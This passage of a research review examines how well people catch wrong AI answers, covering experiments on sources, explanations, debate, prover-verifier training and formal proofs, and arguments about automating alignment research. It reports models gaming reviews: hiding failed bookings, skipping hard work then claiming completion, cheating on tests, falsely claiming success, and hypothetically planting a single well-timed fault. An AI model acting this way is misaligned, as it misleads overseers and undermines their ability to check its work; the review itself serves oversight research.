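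A more radical design gives people evidence for and against each option but no recommendation. Kornowicz (2024) tested it in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* by asking participants to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual and could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. One group could click to see which facts the AI treated as evidence of a high income and which as evidence of a low one. This group's estimates were not significantly better than those of other groups, and its members engaged little with the evidence.

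Kornowicz notes that Le and others had found the opposite in an experiment on house prices, where evidence without a recommendation improved decisions and took no extra time. That experiment showed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. The tasks, incentives and number of decisions also differed, so it is unclear why the results conflict. Kornowicz's disappointing result would be expected anyway under Fok and Weld's argument, because knowing which facts point to a high income doesn't let anyone verify what a person earns.

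### Sources and visible contradictions

Most claims that people ask chatbots about can be checked against a source, and a link can take the reader to it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer, but then checked the sources and found the error.

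The team then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight two-option factual questions. An AI advised them on every question and was right on half. The researchers had prepared its responses in advance, with and without an explanation and with and without three links. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. The d' column below is calculated from the acceptance rates, and a negative value means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

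| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so they did more than make people generally wary. The difference between these two effects is statistically reliable. But when people saw an explanation as well as sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. People with sources were also still close to guessing, with a d' of 0.15, where zero means being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

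The sources may have helped so little because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The other 63% of those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The sources were all real and relevant, and most of their content was accurate. People would get less protection from a chatbot that cited weak or irrelevant pages.

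Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, the AI said yes, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did not control which explanations contradicted themselves, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment also can't show how many right answers people would reject over a harmless slip.

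### Putting the evidence on the page

People may skip sources because opening them takes effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also part of Sun's thesis, removed most of that effort. Its 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The two documents the AI had used were in boxes beside the verdict, and each opened with one click. In earlier studies with links, people clicked in only 10–28% of cases. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

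Other features of the experiment probably contributed to this result along with the layout. Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which directs attention to whether the verdict is sound. The researchers adopted this question and a five-minute limit per claim after pilot tests. The documents were also short, and nothing else on the screen could distract participants.

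One group saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

| Shown with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
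| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and d' was about 1.0 in all three. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence in front of them. This fits the data, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment does not measure how much the evidence helped. The d' of 1.0 is not comparable with Kim's much lower figures, because Kim's team chose questions that mislead people.

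The last column shows that people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. This did no detectable harm here, perhaps because one document was often enough, but anyone who read only the explanation would not notice if it misreported its sources. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less.

The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality. In the experiment on approval training described earlier, evaluators likewise believed invented economic figures.

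### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

Sometimes a reviewer cannot check the evidence because it is too long or too technical. Another AI could then look for the flaws. Researchers test this idea by comparing two formats, consultancy and debate. In consultancy, one advisor argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one.

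Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues' training experiment. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges never saw, and the judges could not guess the answers from general knowledge. The advisors could read the whole story and show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Most advisors were people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, but GPT-4 took their place in some sessions.

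*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same source and only AI advisors. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. People judged the results in both studies.

| Advisors | Accuracy of human judges, consultancy | Accuracy of human judges, debate |
|---|---|---|
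| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, selected for persuasiveness (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

In Khan's study, people with no advisor scored 60%. People scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, both in Khan's study and with human advisors in Michael's study. With ordinary GPT-4 advisors, there was no detectable difference between the two formats.

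In a debate, one AI defends each answer, so the judge can't simply accept what the AI says. This prevents acceptance bias from affecting the verdict, although a judge may still favour the smoother speaker. In consultancy, the bias can cause many errors. Michael and colleagues report that human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The overall accuracy of 74% then implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers. A judge who was equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but had no bias towards accepting or rejecting them, would score about 76%. Removing the bias therefore explains little of the rise to 84% in debate. Most of the rise must have come from judges having better information or using it better.

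The judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judges had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, who had no reason to volunteer it, whereas an opponent would. An opponent can also counter the real but irrelevant quotations of Wen's trained model by showing what comes next in the story.

Debates were shorter too, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges often went wrong because the honest debater had left out useful evidence (46% of mistakes), the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%), or the judge had stopped after a single round (25%). These percentages are based on only about two dozen debates that judges got wrong.

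Timing weakens the comparison between human debate and human consultancy. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. The difference in accuracy is also only just significant (p = 0.04). Khan's result is firmer, with p = 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript. When judges could question the advisors during the exchange, debate still did better than consultancy (p = 0.048), but the questions did not make debate more accurate.

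Khan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, published by Parrish and others in 2022, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. The opponent's criticism may need a longer exchange to have an effect, though the studies also differ in other ways.

### What happens as the advisors grow more persuasive

Debate can help with more capable AI only if it keeps working as the arguments improve. Khan and colleagues tested this by varying how many candidate arguments the selecting model chose from, and by using weaker and stronger language models as advisors. They ranked debaters by win rate, without using the correct answers.

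As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, so judges became more accurate. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness strengthened arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, and accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the models started with little skill at defending falsehoods, because RLHF had trained them to be honest, and so had more room to improve.

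This is the most hopeful result for checking capable AI, but the judges in these tests were language models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. The human judges in Khan's study saw advisors of only one strength. The nearest evidence from human judges comes from Michael's study, which compared student debaters with GPT-4 as advisors. With the students, who were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debate (84%, compared with 78% with GPT-4) and less accurate in consultancy (74%, compared with 80%). These differences match the trend among AI judges, but neither was statistically significant.

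Judges who questioned GPT-4 as a consultant were, surprisingly, right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). When it defended the wrong answer, they could often catch it in a clumsy falsehood or get it to make the case for the other side. When it defended the right answer, it could never quite dispel their doubts. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so newer ones may not share this weakness.

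Both studies also relied on quotations that software had verified. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell which story was real. As in Fok and Weld's condition, the judge needs something to check, and the opponent helps by finding the part worth checking. Hearing both sides has helped less without verified quotations. When ChatGPT argued both for and against claims from Wikipedia, people did no better than with the source paragraphs alone.

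The 88% accuracy that judges reached with debate is not always an improvement. GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of a similar set of questions correctly when it could read the story, so asking it directly would have been more accurate than holding a debate. Debate is useful when there is reason to doubt that the AI will answer honestly, or when its own answers would be less accurate than a judge's verdict. Judges' confidence can help identify which verdicts are more reliable. In Khan's study, excluding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

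### Training models to write checkable answers

All of these measures leave the model's answers unchanged or add to them. A developer could instead train a model to give answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes an attempt to do this with grade-school math problems. Training on correctness alone had made the solutions harder for people to evaluate, so the researchers also required that a much smaller model be able to tell whether a solution was right.

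The method uses three roles, which the researchers train in turns. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful writer earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a deceptive writer earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each batch of deceptive solutions trains the verifier on tricks it had missed, so the helpful writer must then produce solutions that pass a verifier that is harder to fool. Without the deceptive writer, the helpful one might learn to produce whatever a naive verifier accepts, which is the problem with ordinary reward models.

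The researchers then had people grade the solutions under a time limit. As the models' training went on, the graders became more accurate on the helpful writer's solutions and less accurate on the deceptive writer's. The improvement suggests that a small model can stand in for a hurried person during training, at least in simple mathematics. The decline shows that the same procedure also produces a model that is good at fooling people, which a developer would have to keep under control.

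The most important figure for someone checking answers is how many of the helpful writer's own mistakes people catch. If most of its solutions are correct, graders could also judge them more accurately just by accepting more of them.

Training a model to be checkable improves its accuracy less than training it on correctness alone. The method also depends on problems with known answers, because it has to label solutions as right or wrong. These are the problems where people least need help with checking. The researchers hope that later work will need few known answers or none.

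Pang and colleagues later tested a similar idea in the image-description experiment discussed above, and people caught more of the resulting model's errors. But they judged only wrong descriptions, so it is unclear whether they would also have rejected more of the right ones.

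## What the findings imply for checking capable AI systems

One plan for controlling AI systems that outperform people is to have the AI do the work and people judge it. The plan depends on work being easier to judge than to do. It matters most for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers want AI to do much of that research. If people accept a convincing but wrong safety result, developers may build the next system on it.

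### Whether judging is easier than doing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that people only need an AI that is good enough at alignment research, and can then spend their time evaluating its work rather than working out how to align every future system themselves.

Leike's examples include football fans, who can tell which team is winning, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones they could never build. His most telling example is academic reviewing, where quality is notoriously hard to judge. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

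That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Reviewers who miss the same errors would also agree.

One of Leike's own exceptions is nutritional supplements. Shoppers can't tell what a supplement contains without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor ones. He also warned that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this would approve the training code.

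In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth concludes that checking is easier than solving only among problems that are easy to check.

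In the comments on the post, a critic argued that a client can send back any program that is hard to judge and ask for a clearer one. A defender of Wentworth's view answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem clear but aren't. The defender added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

The critic then pointed out that AI can help with the search. Finding a security hole in a program is hard, but confirming a reported one is usually easy. Another participant objected that fixing confirmed faults never shows that none remain.

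Much of the dispute depends on this difference between confirming a fault and confirming that there are none. The experiments give the critic some support. Judges did better when an opposing debater pointed out weaknesses, and Leike cites a study in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws. But people often did no better than the AI when they had to decide for themselves whether an answer was sound. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnoses, for instance, were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

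Wentworth's later posts concern people who don't know what to look for. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares them to a client who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Such a client may accept work that only looks right, and can't use trial and error to correct a failure they haven't noticed. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth predicts that close study of most things in his house would reveal flaws he would have paid to avoid. A commenter reported the opposite, that studying popular products mostly revealed clever features, though neither gives data.

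Leike's best reply is that if good alignment research were no easier to recognise than to produce, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the rest. This is a good reason to think that researchers can judge such work to some extent. But a field can recognise some good ideas and still accept many bad ones.

### Which tasks people can check

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by Jason Wei, discusses which tasks people can check and how to make more of them checkable. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to verify, because such tasks are the easiest to train on. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can make checking much quicker. Wei also describes tasks where checking takes longer than producing an answer. For example, finding out whether a diet of bison and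 broccoli is healthy would take years, though anyone can propose it in a few seconds.

Alignment research includes both kinds of task. Anthropic researchers (2026) had AI agents try to reduce failures such as deception and flattery in other models, partly because public benchmarks exist for many of them. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research nearly as well as they evaluate ordinary science. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it.

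Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic than ever in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Newer models had behaved better in automated tests, and researchers could still read and understand what the models produced. He argued that people only need to build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, and that they could follow its work. But his team had made little progress on hard tasks without a clear standard of success, and he called supervising work that people can't understand an unsolved problem.

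Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automating alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Alignment researchers must make judgments that people often get wrong, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a mistaken safety verdict in alignment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) makes the related argument that the most direct way to test a safety measure may be too dangerous to try.

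Bowkis and colleagues also warn that individually sound papers can together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is false, the chance is about 5%. A reviewer who checked every paper correctly but treated them as independent could therefore underestimate the danger about fiftyfold.

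Researchers are looking for training methods that don't depend on people judging the hardest work. One approach is to train a model on easy tasks and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods against three realistic difficulties, and none was reliable on all three.

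### Accidental, rewarded and deliberate errors

How hard an error is to catch depends partly on how it arose. A system trained only to be accurate will make some convincing mistakes, but only by accident. The classifiers that labelled reviews and skin images were trained this way. ChatGPT's mistakes about Wikipedia claims and GPT-4's wrong diagnoses are similar, although developers had trained both models partly on human ratings. People still missed many of these errors. For example, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts that ChatGPT explained.

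Training a model on approval favours the errors that raters miss, as with the model that learned to hide failed bookings from simulated users. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the most direct evidence that such training makes errors harder to catch, although it is unclear from the later audit how often ordinary training does this.

More recent models show signs of the same problem. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. On large projects, Opus 4.5 often skipped the trickier parts and then reported that it had finished. Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers score such tasks in training, and doesn't think the models were deliberately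 sabotaging the work.

His account is one user's experience with unusually difficult projects. He thought it about 70% likely that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on work that is very hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Those figures don't measure how often a reviewer would have been fooled.

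Researchers told models to mislead people in several experiments, including those with false explanations of news headlines, advisors who argued for wrong answers, and dishonest debaters. The researchers also chose the question and the side the model would defend. A system that misled people for its own ends could choose when to do so. For example, it could do good work for months, then put a single fault where nobody was likely to look. In the experiment with advisors, a record of good advice made a later falsehood far more persuasive, which suggests that this approach might work well.

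Evidence about accidental errors doesn't show how well people would catch deliberate ones. If reviewers catch 70% of a model's accidental mistakes, a system trying to mislead them would look for errors like the 30% they miss. Evidence about deliberate deception may not apply to other errors either. The probe that almost perfectly identified sabotaged programs did little better than guessing on Wen's approval-trained model.

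### What an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval is useful only if it makes an answer more likely to be right. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, and let H and F again be the shares of right and wrong answers that reviewers accept. Then

share of approved answers that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

In one of Wen's reading experiments, training the model raised human acceptance of its wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1%. If we assume that half of all answers are right and that reviewers accept 80% of the right ones, this increase lowers the share of approved answers that are right from 66% to 55%, barely above the 50% for unchecked answers.

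| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Approved answers right, if reviewers accept 41.0% of wrong ones | Approved answers right, if reviewers accept 65.1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% |

Most approved answers are right when the AI is nearly always right, but largely because the AI itself is accurate. If the AI is usually wrong, as it may be on the hardest problems, most approved answers are wrong even at the lower rate.

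Wen's rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they may not hold for all its wrong answers. The assumed 80% approval rate for right answers may also be too high after training, since people seem to have approved fewer of them. If they approved only 70%, an approved answer would be right 52% of the time.

Mistaken approvals do more damage when developers use approvals as labels for further training. If half the answers are right, the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 34% to 45%. The gap in approval rates between right and wrong answers also shrinks, from 39 percentage points to 15, so training the next model rewards correctness less relative to persuasiveness. Developers might not notice, because the overall approval rate would rise from 61% to 73% with no improvement in accuracy. Wen and colleagues warn that checking a few examples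 by hand may not reveal the problem, since the developers doing the checking can be misled too.

Collecting more ratings of each answer may do little to solve the problem. Suppose three people judge each answer independently and the majority decides. If each person accepts 41.0% of wrong answers, the share of approved answers that are right rises from 66% with one judge to 71% with three. If each accepts 65.1%, the share stays at about 55%, because a majority is even more likely than one person to accept a wrong answer. Requiring all three to approve would raise it to 65%, but would reject about half of the right answers. That gain would be smaller if the same arguments fooled all three people.

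### How far the experiments extrapolate

The experiments understate how well careful professional reviewers can detect wrong answers, because participants usually had a few minutes per answer, no specialised tools and little to lose by being wrong. A laboratory can give an expert days to examine an important result, repeat the experiment, and use other AI systems to look for faults. People solving mazes accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake, so a reviewer with more to lose may check more carefully.

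However, the experiments' time limits don't make their results too pessimistic about all reviewing. Wen and colleagues note that companies train and advertise models using public ratings, which often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. The evaluators in their study had more time and more reason to be accurate. Reviewers also have less time for each item as AI produces more work. According to MIT Sloan, AI systems are producing more code than anyone can realistically audit, and companies often release it anyway.

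Many experiments also withheld information that a reviewer would normally have. Judges in the debate studies couldn't read the story, and doctors diagnosed skin diseases without a patient history. These results underestimate how well people can check work when they have the missing facts. They may better indicate how well people can check work so advanced that they have the facts but can't interpret them.

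Other features of the experiments make checking future systems look easier than it will be. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judgment, so they choose questions that people have already settled. Participants also saw wrong answers often, in many cases a quarter or half of the time, which gave them reason to stay alert. Someone supervising a reliable system might see hundreds of good answers before an important error.

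Most of the models studied were also older and weaker than those people use now. Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same questions and could better help reviewers find the mistakes that remain. But people also give newer models harder work, and these models may argue more persuasively. GPT-5 persuaded people more often than human advisors did, whether it was right or wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues expect some future errors to be unlike any that human researchers make. For example, an AI agent might name a file in a way that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested, and few reviewers would think to look for this. Some safety arguments may also rely on ideas that people can't follow. Experiments that allow only a few minutes of reading can't show how reviewers would cope with such problems, and giving reviewers more time might not help.

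### Proofs that a computer can check

For some tasks, a mechanical check can replace a reviewer's judgment. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. An AI's confident tone or eloquent commentary can't get a proof with a gap accepted.

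People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it works. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

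People can often save effort by checking a statement instead of its proof, because the statement can be much shorter. But persuasion can still affect whether they accept the statement. If an AI writes it and explains it in plain English, a reader may check the explanation and miss a condition that the statement leaves out. Reviewers should also check any unproved assumptions the proof relies on.

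Many questions are hard to state formally. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post imagines an AI that proves a particular fridge is best for him. He could follow every step of the proof and still not know whether its assumptions about what he values were right. He adds that stating formally what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls formal methods an important part of AI safety but warns against claiming too much for them.

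A computer runs software tests, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result the way it can change a person's opinion. But unlike a proof, tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The programs in Wen's experiment could pass every test an evaluator wrote and still be wrong.

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that checking AI work with proofs and tests will spread to other fields. He imagines documents with a checklist on which several language models confirm that the facts are accurate or the main idea is new. These models would be using judgment, so a misleading argument could affect them too. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports by other AI systems, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

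### What reviewers and laboratories should measure

A laboratory that relies on approval should measure how often its reviewers accept wrong answers, and report this separately from how often they accept right ones. It can mix tasks with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 judgments of wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, collecting that many from ordinary work would take about 4,000 reviews, so the laboratory would need to add wrong answers on purpose. These should be the model's own mistakes where possible, because errors invented for the test may be easier to spot.

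The laboratory should repeat the measurement after each major round of training, with similar reviewers and time limits. As in Wen's experiment, the comparison should include questions the model gets wrong both before and after the training. Some reviewers should see the answer without its explanation, so the laboratory can measure the explanation's effect.

Accidental, rewarded and deliberate errors need separate tests. To study errors that training rewards, a laboratory could generate many wrong answers to each question, then compare how reviewers judge the one its reward model scores highest and one picked at random. For deliberate errors, Bowkis and colleagues propose telling an AI agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, then having a second team try to find them with AI assistance.

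Laboratories should also measure how often reviewers miss the same errors. When two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong answers, 16% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 40% do if they miss the same ones. In the second case, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. The same applies to AI reviewers, especially if they come from the same developer or were trained on similar data.

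A simpler check is to examine a random sample of approved work far more thoroughly. This directly estimates how often approvals are right. The second examination should rely on new experiments, mechanical checks, or experts who haven't read the AI's argument, because an expert who has read it may make the same mistake as the first reviewer.

For research that is too hard to score directly, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes: giving non-experts work that specialists can reliably judge, or using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. A laboratory could use the first to see how often reviewers accept wrong answers as tasks move further beyond their expertise. If acceptance rises steadily, the laboratory has good reason not to rely on its own experts' approval of work they don't understand.
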